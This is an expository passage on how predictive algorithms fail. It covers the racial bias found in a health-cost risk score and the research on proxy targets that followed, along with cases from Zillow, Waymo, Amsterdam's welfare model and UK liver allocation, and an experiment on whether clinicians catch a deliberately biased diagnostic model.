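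Laboratory results also have a weakness, because they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests. But the two kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. Undiagnosed illness, which the diabetes survey suggested may be more common among Black patients, would probably make the true gap larger.

A hospital that compared only selection rates might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients, who made up 11.9% of patient-years but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. They were over-represented because they were sicker, averaging 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2 for White patients, but their illness warranted an even higher share.

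### Swapping patients to measure the gap

To work out how many places in the programme the gap amounted to, the researchers simulated a score that treated equally ill patients alike. They took a White patient above the cut-off and a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next pair was equally ill.

Suppose a programme has ten places, held by two Black patients and eight White patients. The White patients have 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 conditions. The Black patients just below the cut-off have 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The first swap gives the place of the White patient with one condition to the Black patient with six. Two more swaps give the places of the White patients with two conditions to the Black patients with five and four. The next White patient and the next Black patient have three conditions each, so the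 swapping stops, and Black patients now hold five of the ten places.

In the hospital's data, this procedure raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The paper's abstract describes this as an increase in the share of Black patients "receiving additional help", but the simulation measured only who scored above that threshold. Only 1.3% of patient-years led to enrolment, so many patients in the top 3% never joined the programme.

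A real algorithm would probably not reach 46.5%. The simulation uses the conditions patients had during the year, which a model has to predict in advance. It also moves only Black patients into the programme, although some White patients below the cut-off were presumably sicker than some above it. The figure shows the size of the gap, but a hospital that changed its target would probably see a smaller shift.

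### Accurate about cost

The audit could find the cause because the researchers knew what the algorithm was trained to predict. When they compared its scores with actual spending, the racial gap almost disappeared. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A team that tested whether Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs would have passed this model.

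Black patients had higher average annual costs than White patients, $8,442 against $7,540, because they were sicker. But their costs were $1,801 lower than those of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 lower than those of White patients with the same specific illnesses. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The algorithm had almost no prediction error, but there was a large gap between its target, cost, and its goal, identifying need.

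The claims data cannot show why spending differed. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for insured people, who may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children. They also suggest that discrimination, poor communication and distrust of doctors may reduce the care that Black patients receive. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted significantly more preventive care than those assigned to White doctors.

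Predicting cost was a conventional choice. The programme aimed partly to save money, claims data record spending precisely, and people who need more care usually cost more. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. That comparison would favour a product that predicted spending well, even if it ranked patients poorly by illness.

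### Training on a different target

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data with the same method and inputs, again without race, changing only the target. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They trained on a random two-thirds of the data and tested on the rest. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above its 97th percentile.

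| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the Black share of the top group. The new top group accounted for less of the hospital's total spending but almost as much of its avoidable spending, 18.2% compared with 18.7% before the change. Avoidable spending is arguably closer to the programme's purpose. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, such programmes mainly prevent crises that lead to expensive emergency care, and they increase some other costs, such as primary care.

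The comparison isolates the effect of the target better than a comparison with the commercial score would, because the new cost model was trained on this hospital's patients and the commercial algorithm on national data. That difference may be why Black patients made up 14.1% of the new model's top group and 17.7% of the commercial algorithm's.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need. It treats mild and severe cases of the same illness alike and leaves out illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. The experiment shows that choosing between targets that all seem reasonable can change who gets help, but it does not prove that the count is the right target.

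### What the doctors' decisions changed

The score alone did not determine who joined the programme, because doctors also considered patients above the 55th percentile. The doctors had information that the algorithm lacked and could have corrected some of its errors. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled with those whom four simulated rules would have selected for the same number of places.

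| How patients got a place | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted illness overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

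The random rule selects patients at the actual enrolment rate for each level of the score, regardless of anything else about them. Under this rule, 18.3% of enrolled patients would be Black, compared with 19.2% in reality. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but they report a p-value of 0.83 for this difference, so chance could easily explain it. The patients actually enrolled also had no more chronic conditions than those the random rule would have selected.

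Enrolment depended on more than the doctors' choices. Patients had to attend particular practices, live outside nursing homes and keep the same insurance, and the data leave out many other administrative and personal reasons. Some doctors may also have chosen patients who seemed likely to respond to a nurse's help over sicker patients. The table therefore shows how little the whole process corrected the score, but not how good any doctor's judgement was.

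### The developer's fix and the regulators

After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the work on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

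This replication extends the result from one hospital to a national population, but the company ran it and the paper reports only one measure of bias. The fix was experimental, and although the researchers hoped to include an improved version in a future release, the paper gives no evidence that any hospital received one.

Press reports identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, asking it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule requiring health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This algorithm used age and sex but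 not race, so a search for tools that use race would have missed it.

The audit covered one product, so it does not show how many similar tools still predict cost or how large the gap is in each. But the gap came from lower spending on equally ill Black patients, which is not specific to this product. A hospital that uses a score trained on cost should therefore expect the same problem until it has compared the scores with its own patients' health.

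### When more inputs make the model worse

Hospitals that buy a score often cannot change its target, and sometimes no better target exists. Developers usually try to improve a model by adding inputs, but this can make the model worse when the target is a proxy. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove under what conditions this happens.

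They compare a model that uses all the available inputs with a smaller one that leaves some out. Each model predicts the average value of the proxy for people with the same inputs. Their theorem gives the difference between the two models' average squared errors in predicting the real goal:

error of the full model − error of the smaller model = V − 2C

V is the average squared change that the extra inputs make to the predictions. C is the covariance between the full model's predictions and the real goal among people who are alike in the other inputs. C is positive if the extra inputs tend to raise the predictions of people whose true values are higher, and negative if they tend to lower them. Extra inputs reduce the error only if C is more than half of V. If C is zero or negative, the smaller model is better whenever the extra inputs change the predictions at all.

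In a hypothetical group of patients who all have three recorded illnesses, half live near a clinic and half live far away. Those nearby have average costs of $10,000 a year, which is also what the care they need would cost. Those far away have average costs of $6,000 because they see doctors less. This also makes them more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses, so the care they need would cost $11,000. The table gives all figures in thousands of dollars and leaves out the variation within each half, which adds the same amount to both models' errors.

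| Model | Prediction, near | Prediction, far | Squared error on cost | Squared error on need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without distance | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6.5 |
| With distance | 10 | 6 | 0 | 12.5 |

Adding distance removes the error in predicting cost but nearly doubles the error in predicting need, from 6.5 to 12.5. It moves each prediction by 2, so V is 4. The changes go in the wrong direction, and C is −1. The formula gives 4 + 2 = 6, which matches the increase in error.

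Extra inputs generally help a model, as developers expect, if the proxy differs from the goal only by random noise that is unrelated to the goal or the inputs. They can do harm if one of them affects how the proxy is recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of predicting arrests as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Knowing the area helps a model predict the next arrest but can mislead it about the next offence.

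The researchers tested this by comparing models with and without area as an input, using records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one US county. Because nobody can observe all the offences people commit, they simulated them under different assumptions about the link between area and crime. The model without area was better if people in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same arrest record, and the model with area was better if they were sufficiently more likely to do so. A team can measure how an input relates to the proxy, but it usually has to assume how it relates to the goal.

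Health data allow a more direct test, since they record illness as well as cost. Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish real patient records, so they released an artificial dataset with similar statistical patterns. In a 2023 preprint of the same paper, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models on these data to predict cost. The first used 150 inputs, and the second used 128 inputs about current health, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. For every size of programme they tried, the second model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients.

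The experiment removed 22 inputs at once, so it does not show which of them caused the harm. Removing them is also a partial remedy, because a model without past costs as inputs still learns to predict future costs. A hospital with good data on illness would do better to first consider changing what the model predicts.

### Choosing among several targets

A hospital may care about illness, emergencies and spending all at once. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) used the artificial data to examine how much the weight given to each goal affects individual patients. They trained separate models to predict total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, put the predictions on a common scale and combined them in a weighted average. Giving one target all the weight is the same as using its model alone.

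A computer search can find the weights that give each patient the highest and lowest possible rank. If a patient is selected under some weights and rejected under others, the decision depends on a choice that somebody has to justify. This was true of nearly 5% of cases. For comparison, the researchers kept one target and considered all linear models that predicted it almost as well as the best one. Switching among these models changed the decision in only about 1% to 2% of cases, depending on the target, so the choice of target affected more people than the choice among these models.

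When the programme had places for the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected kept their places under every possible weighting. A hospital could admit those patients to the programme with some confidence and examine the remaining cases more closely.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients in the top 3%. They found a weighting of 95% on chronic conditions, 5% on total cost and none on avoidable cost. The patients selected this way still accounted for a reasonable share of each outcome. But because the search maximised one group's share rather than matching places to need, it shows how far a hospital could raise that share, not which weights it should use.

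Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, tried to detect a poorly chosen prediction target from a small sample. They estimated how many examples a neural network needs to learn the patterns in each group's data. If the numbers for high-risk Black and White patients are very different, the target probably picks out different kinds of people in the two groups.

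They applied it to 1,024 patients from the same study, half of them Black and half White. When total cost defined high risk, the estimates for the two groups differed by a statistically significant factor of about 1.4. When chronic conditions defined high risk, they found no significant difference. A hospital could run this check before collecting much data. However, a label that misses the same illnesses in both groups could pass, so passing does not show that a label measures need.

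### An overall error of almost zero

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, returned to the artificial data to look for errors that averages hide. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, using a curve that kept patients in the same order. This conversion is the researchers' interpretation, since the hospital never used the score to predict how many conditions a patient had.

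Overall, the converted score looked accurate, predicting 1.35 conditions per patient-year when the actual average was 1.36. The researchers then grouped similar patients. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict illness from the previous year's records, and counted two patients as similar if many of the trees sorted them into the same final branch. They formed the groups on one part of the data and measured errors on another.

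The forest produced five groups. In one of them, patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, the score was too low by 0.78 conditions. This group made up a third of patient-years. In the four healthier groups, the score was too high by between 0.19 and 0.72, or about 0.39 on average, so the errors cancel across all patients. A second way of forming groups found a larger error in the 3% of patient-years with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, where the score predicted 4.3 conditions and patients had 7.7.

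The score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. This is partly because 49% of Black patient-years, but only 33% of White ones, fell in the high blood pressure group, where the score was too low for both. But the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions more than White patients' within the same group, by 0.61 in the high blood pressure group. About 0.2 of the overall gap comes from Black patients' larger share in that group and the rest from differences within groups, according to a rough calculation from these figures that treats the four healthier groups as one. Correcting the average error for very ill patients would therefore leave most of the racial gap in place.

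Modenesi and colleagues also trained two simple models that differed only in whether they predicted cost or illness. The cost model made errors in the same groups as the commercial score, while the illness model had no detectable error in any group. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, and the illness model did not. An audit that compared only Black and White patients would have missed this difference between women and men.

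This audit still relies on recorded diagnoses. The largest overestimate, 0.92 predicted conditions against 0.20 recorded, was for patients with relatively high costs but no routine laboratory tests. Some may have been healthy people with expensive injuries, and others may have had illnesses that nobody had tested for. The follow-up papers all use the same artificial records from one hospital, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across four separate hospitals would be.

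### Who is sickest and who would benefit

A programme with limited places does the most good when it admits the people it would help most. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that identifying them requires estimating the programme's effect on each patient, and that health systems avoid this by assuming the sickest patients benefit most. The audit also relies on this assumption, since it compares how sick patients are at equal scores.

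The patients with the greatest need do not always benefit most from extra help. Suppose a nurse's help would lower one patient's chance of an emergency admission from 60% to 58%, and another's from 30% to 15%. A perfect ranking by need would put the first patient ahead, although helping the second would prevent over seven times as many admissions on average.

A programme in Camden, New Jersey, sent nurses, social workers and community health workers to support people with complex problems who had repeatedly been in hospital. In a trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020, Finkelstein and colleagues randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to usual care. About 62% of each group returned to hospital within 180 days. Admissions among the programme's patients fell sharply compared with the six months before they joined, but they fell by a similar amount in the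 usual-care group. People often join such programmes when they are at their worst, and many would have improved anyway.

If the hospital's programme in the 2019 audit was as ineffective as Camden's, a fairer score would have given Black patients more places without making them healthier. But the Camden trial tested one programme, on patients who had just been in hospital, and measured its effect mainly by readmissions. Its margin of error also allowed for a reduction in readmissions of up to about six percentage points. The audit covered primary care patients, for whom a nurse might prevent a first crisis, and it cites studies suggesting that such programmes can work.

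The objection also doesn't justify predicting cost. Defending cost as a target requires showing that expensive patients benefit more from the programme than equally ill patients who cost less, and the audit contains no evidence that they do. Black patients who now receive less ordinary care might gain more than others from a dedicated nurse, or less if they distrust the hospital. The records are not enough to tell which is true, because they include each patient's health either with the programme or without it, never both.

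A hospital could start to measure how much the programme helps by comparing patients just above and just below its automatic cut-off. People at the 96.9th and 97.1st percentiles have almost the same predicted cost, so a clear difference in their later health would probably come from the programme. This comparison would measure the benefit only for patients near the cut-off, and the estimate would be imprecise if many of those above it never enrolled. Offering some places by lottery among eligible patients would give a more reliable estimate for a wider range of people, and the hospital could then train a model to predict the benefit.

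## Case reports from housing, transport, welfare and organ allocation

Outsiders rarely get the access that the auditors of the health-cost algorithm had. They usually learn of a failure from a company's accounts, a lawsuit, a public hearing or a journalist's request for documents, and have to work out the cause from whatever information these sources provide.

### Zillow's home-buying programme

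Zillow runs US property websites and publishes the Zestimate, a computer estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it also began buying homes for cash, renovating them and reselling them, under a programme called Zillow Offers. On Zillow's November 2021 earnings call, chief executive Rich Barton said the company had wanted to make a market in homes without betting on their prices. That required accurate forecasts of prices three to six months ahead. Zillow aimed for an average result within 2% of breaking even.

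In the second quarter of 2021 the programme made an average profit of 5.76%. In the third quarter the company bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. It expected a loss of 5% to 7% for the fourth quarter. On 2 November Zillow (2021) cut the book value of its homes by about $304 million and announced that it would close the programme and lay off about a quarter of its staff. Zillow's annual report puts the write-down for the whole year at $407.9 million, and its full-year results show a pre-tax loss of $881 million for the division.

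This can happen even while prices are rising. Chief financial officer Allen Parker told investors that prices had risen faster than forecast early in the year, and that growth then slowed sharply. Suppose a company pays $400,000 for a house because prices have been rising by 1.5% a month, and expects to sell it six months later for about $436,000. If growth slows to 0.5% a month, the house sells for about $412,000. The $24,000 shortfall is 6% of the purchase price. This is concept shift, since the same house on the same street now leads to a different price six months later.

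Investors who sued Zillow blame its managers rather than its pricing algorithm. According to the allegations set out in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024), Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and started "Project Ketchup" to buy homes faster. Managers allegedly raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. Zillow also offered contractors smaller jobs at lower rates, so many of them turned work down and unsold houses piled up. The investors' complaint, published by the law firm Kessler Topaz, claims that executives thought the model was pricing homes too low and decided to override it. The judge described these claims to rule on whether investors could sue as a group, and did not decide whether they were true.

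Three figures for each house would largely settle the dispute: the model's price, Zillow's offer and the resale price. If the model valued a house at $400,000, managers offered $420,000 and it sold for $395,000, then $20,000 of the loss came from the managers and $5,000 from the forecast. These figures could still mislead, because the spring profits suggest that the model had been pricing homes too low, so the managers may have been correcting a real error at about the time it disappeared.

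Sellers' choices may have made things worse. Barton said only about 10% of serious sellers took Zillow's offer. If a model overvalues half of all houses by 5% and undervalues the other half by 5%, its average error is zero. But owners who know their homes well reject the low offers and accept the high ones, so the company overpays for every house it buys. How much this cost Zillow is unknown. The renovation backlog added holding costs and also required longer forecasts, because a house that sells three months late needs a price forecast three months further ahead.

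Barton's own explanation involved both the forecasts and the business. He thought Zillow could fix its operations and, in most markets, its forecasting. But he also thought it would need to grow to perhaps 10 or 20 times its size to make steady profits, and errors like those of 2021 could then put the whole company at risk.

Zillow denies fraud. KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* quotes the company's lawyers as saying that it disclosed all the risks of a venture that did not work out. Zillow also argued that press and analyst reports had quantified its forecasting difficulties seven times without moving the share price (Real Estate News, 2026, *Heavy-hitters back Zillow's SCOTUS petition in securities case*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal in October 2026. Later that month, Zillow told the trial judge that it would pay $212.5 million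 to settle (Corso, 2026, *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit*). The judge still has to approve the deal (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). If that happens, the trial planned for September 2027 will not take place, and no court will rule on whether the model or the managers caused the losses.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in front of dark junctions and others in the middle of them. Waymo suspended its service.

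The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counts more than 1,500 robotaxis that stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and firefighters or other emergency crews moved at least two of the cars. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but occasionally ask for confirmation before going, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The company said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power failure. It also said that the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests and that slow replies added to the congestion.

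Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests an hour from cars and usually receive 20. If 300 arrive in one hour, 200 are still waiting at the end, and the last car in the queue will wait two more hours. The service can break down even if each car handles a dark junction as well as it did in testing. A test at a single junction would miss this failure because it treats each request as a separate event. A power cut makes the requests happen together, which violates the independence part of the IID assumption.

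Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock across the city mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. That is plausible, since human drivers were stuck too, but it doesn't easily explain why people had to collect so many cars. We also can't calculate a failure rate from the company's 7,000 successes and the 1,500 stalls, because one car may have crossed many junctions and some cars stalled between them.

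Waymo responded by updating the software across its fleet to cope better with power cuts. Fewer confirmation requests would shorten the queue, but a car sends one when its software is uncertain, so a car that sends fewer may sometimes go when it should wait. The update was also a response to one kind of emergency, and others may differ. In California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, asked what would have happened if thousands of robotaxis had blocked the roads during an earthquake. City supervisors later held a hearing on the failure and how to prevent another.

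### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's Smart Check picked out welfare applications for staff to investigate. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, the model uses 15 pieces of data and learned from past cases. The city said its analysis found that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic, including age, nationality and country of birth. It also claimed that the model was better than a member of staff at judging which applications were worth investigating.

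The city then tried the model on live applications and found that it was neither fair nor effective. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, brought this to wide attention in June 2025 with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants. They reported that an early version wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other applicants. The developers corrected this by changing how much weight each past case had in training, but in the live pilot the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

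One possible explanation is that the correction went too far. If staff can investigate 100 applications and a correction takes 20 migrants off the list, the next 20 people take their places. These people have lower scores, so more of them are probably innocent, and most belong to the groups the model used to flag less.

The live applicants may also have differed from the past cases because of selective labels. Staff had chosen which past applications to investigate, so the model had learned little about the kinds they usually let through without investigation, but in live use it scored those too.

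Chance is a third possible explanation, because pilots are small. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error rate measured on 250 people from one group could be off by nearly 9 percentage points in either direction. The city could have separated the first explanation from the other two by running the corrected and uncorrected models on the same live applications and comparing whom each wrongly flagged.

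People also disagreed about whether the city should have built the model at all. City officials believed the technology could both prevent fraud and protect citizens' rights. Members of the Participation Council, which advises the city on behalf of people who receive welfare, objected. Welfare applicants have no other provider to turn to, and an innocent person who is flagged faces an investigation while waiting for money to live on. Similar projects elsewhere gave the council reason for suspicion. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that Rotterdam had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

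After Amsterdam abandoned its Smart Check model, city staff went on choosing whom to investigate. The city's earlier analysis had found that their choices were less equal than the model's in testing. The failed pilot removed the evidence that the model was an improvement, but it did not show that the staff were fair.

### The UK's score for allocating livers

Before 2018, the UK health service offered livers from deceased donors to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre ranked its own patients by need. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the national scheme that replaced this in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The scheme ranks most patients by a Transplant Benefit Score, which combines two statistical models built from the national transplant registry, one predicting survival on the waiting list and the other predicting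 survival after a transplant. Allen and colleagues tested the scheme in simulation on patients whose records were not used to build the models.

The score measures the difference between the two predictions, and counts only the first five years:

benefit = expected survival over five years with a transplant − expected survival over five years without one

The table shows the effect of the limit on two imaginary patients. For simplicity, it treats their survival times as certain.

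| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with a transplant | Full benefit | Benefit within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 | 35 | 32 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Aged 65 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

The younger patient would gain 22 more years from the liver than the older one, but the older patient ranks first. Most people now live for more than five years after a transplant, so a young patient's main advantage, the years beyond that, counts for almost nothing. Older patients also tend to die sooner on the waiting list than younger patients with similar test results, which raises their predicted benefit. Better predictions would not change the ranking, because every prediction in the table is already perfect and the ranking follows from the time span that the designers chose.

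In 2023 Attia and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that the score also implausibly predicted that some patients with cancer would live longer without a transplant than similar patients who did not have cancer. Selection could produce this pattern, because hospitals generally put cancer patients on the list only while their tumours are small, so the registry may hold few of the patients who die quickly from cancer. The asthma rule in the pneumonia models arose in a similar way, from past medical decisions that were missing from the models' data. The cancer predictions are errors that better data could reduce, unlike the effect of the five-year limit.

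The scheme has had benefits, with fewer patients dying soon after joining the waiting list and death rates evening out between age groups as more livers went to older patients. Its defenders can argue that the old arrangement had neglected older patients. They can also point out that predictions over 10 or 20 years would be much less certain, because the registry has followed fewer patients for that long and treatments have changed in the meantime. But a five-year limit is no more neutral than a 20-year one, and no medical test could justify the choice of limit that moves a young patient down the list. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) were among the doctors who continued the discussion in *The Lancet* that July, in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*.

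### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make the general argument against "predictive optimisation", their term for using machine learning to predict what will happen to individual people and basing decisions about them on those predictions. They examined eight real systems and identified seven flaws that undermine developers' claims that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient.

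Several of the flaws also appear in the studies of hospital models. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the recorded target differs from what people care about, the training data rarely match the conditions of use, and people change their behaviour once a score affects them. Wang and colleagues also argue that technical adjustments can't fix unequal performance between groups, and that a fair appeals process uses up much of the money and time that automation was supposed to save.

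Their remaining objection is that people's lives are hard to predict. The best evidence for this is *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). In that study, 160 teams used detailed records on thousands of US families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, to predict outcomes at 15, such as school grades and eviction. Even the best models predicted poorly, only slightly better than a simple model with four inputs that a researcher had picked.

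Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify each such system, and that a good test score isn't enough. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) raises the prior question of why those who control an automated system are entitled to make the decisions at all. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) turn the social sciences' theory of validity, which concerns whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to, into questions that a team can discuss before it decides to build anything.

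The argument fits the four cases unevenly. Zillow predicted house prices, and Waymo's cars predict what will happen on the road in the next few seconds, so neither is predictive optimisation. Smart Check is a borderline case because it judged whether something was already wrong with an application, which an investigator can check. The unpredictability of people's lives is therefore a weaker objection to it than the mismatch between past and live cases. The liver score fits the definition, but it predicts death from a serious illness, and medical tests are much more informative about that than a family's records are about eviction. Prediction also can't be avoided with livers, because there are too few for everyone and a doctor who gives one to the sickest patient is making a prediction too.

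### Whether human judgement is worse

The usual reply to Wang and colleagues is that somebody has to make these decisions, and people may do it worse. The psychologist Paul Meehl made this case in 1954 by comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules. Grove and Meehl (1996) later reviewed 136 such comparisons, mostly from medicine and psychology. The rule was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were better in eight.

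*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied bail in New York City, where judges have to predict whether a defendant will fail to return to court. The researchers estimated that using a model's predictions could cut the number of people jailed by about 42% with no increase in missed court dates, or cut missed dates by about 25% with the same number jailed. No one can observe whether jailed defendants would have returned to court, so the researchers compared strict judges with lenient ones, whose cases were similar because the courts assigned them more or less at random. These estimates show what a model might achieve, but not what would happen once judges started using one.

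Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on both the bail study and the health-cost audit, has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. The audit supports him, since changing the algorithm's prediction target removed most of the measured bias. Amsterdam's experience is evidence against him, because its developers found and corrected a bias and tested the correction, but a different bias appeared in live use. The main difference may be that the auditors knew the cause of the bias and could measure illness directly, while Amsterdam's developers adjusted a model whose training cases came from earlier staff decisions.

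*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) argues that comparisons between statistical rules and experts also favour the rules because of how researchers score them. If researchers count how often each side correctly predicts a recorded outcome, the rule has a built-in advantage, because its makers designed it to do that. This scoring gives no credit to a doctor for weighing a patient's pain, or to a caseworker for seeing that a form is wrong because the applicant reads poorly.

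Money spent on improving predictions could also be spent in other ways. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses data on long-term unemployment in Germany to compare improving a model with expanding the number of people a programme can reach. If an office can help 100 of the 1,000 people who need it, and 60 of those its model selects are in need, a perfect model would raise the number of people it rightly helps from 60 to 100. Hiring enough staff to help 200 people would raise it to about 120, provided the model stayed as accurate further down the list. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) similarly argues that a prediction system in use is a policy, so its makers should evaluate it as one.

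Finding out whether human judgement is worse therefore requires comparing each system with the people or rules it would replace, using a measure of what the service is meant to achieve. Amsterdam came closer to such a comparison than most, because it published its claims about the existing process and then tested the model on live cases.

### How failures come to light

The four cases don't show how often such systems fail. Zillow's losses became public because it is a publicly traded company that has to report them, and its investors had a reason to sue. Waymo's cars stopped in the street, where people could film them. When a private company's hiring model rejects good applicants, the public doesn't see it, and the applicants never learn why they were turned down. Systems that work normally don't make the news either, so the four reported failures could come from ten systems or ten thousand.

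Openness skews the public record of failures further. Amsterdam tested its model, published an account of it and gave reporters its data, and it became the best-known example of a biased welfare model. Cities that never checked their models had much less to disclose. Counting newspaper stories would therefore make the systems of careful organisations look the most biased.

Causes are also hard to separate, because several things usually go wrong together. During 2021, house price growth changed, Zillow's managers allegedly raised its offers, and its renovations fell behind. To separate their effects, an analyst would need a similar company where only one of these things had happened. Similarly, nobody can rerun the San Francisco power cut with more remote staff. The accounts also come from people with something at stake. Zillow's investors stood to gain if the managers were to blame, and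 Waymo had reasons to emphasise the size of the outage.

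## Whether human oversight catches these failures

When a narrow system fails, companies and lawmakers often respond by requiring a person to check its output. Human oversight includes a nurse who can overrule one alert, a hospital that can test a model and switch it off, and patients' representatives or regulators who can ask why it predicts cost. Each of them sees different evidence. Most experiments have studied people in the nurse's position, looking at one prediction at a time.

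### Diagnosing with a model built to mislead

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised experiment with 457 clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. According to The Hospitalist, they assessed two patients alone, then six with a model's predictions, then one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

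Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased to use shortcuts, such as predicting a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images marking the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

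| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations should have revealed that the model was biased, because they highlighted features unrelated to pneumonia, such as thin bones in the oldest patients. But they recovered only about two of the lost points, a difference that could be due to chance.

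The harm from the biased model was almost four times the benefit from the ordinary one. If those effects held in practice, a model without explanations would leave clinicians worse off once it misled them about more than one patient in five (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 20%). This estimate is rough because the study used written cases, and a doctor who can examine the patient may notice more.

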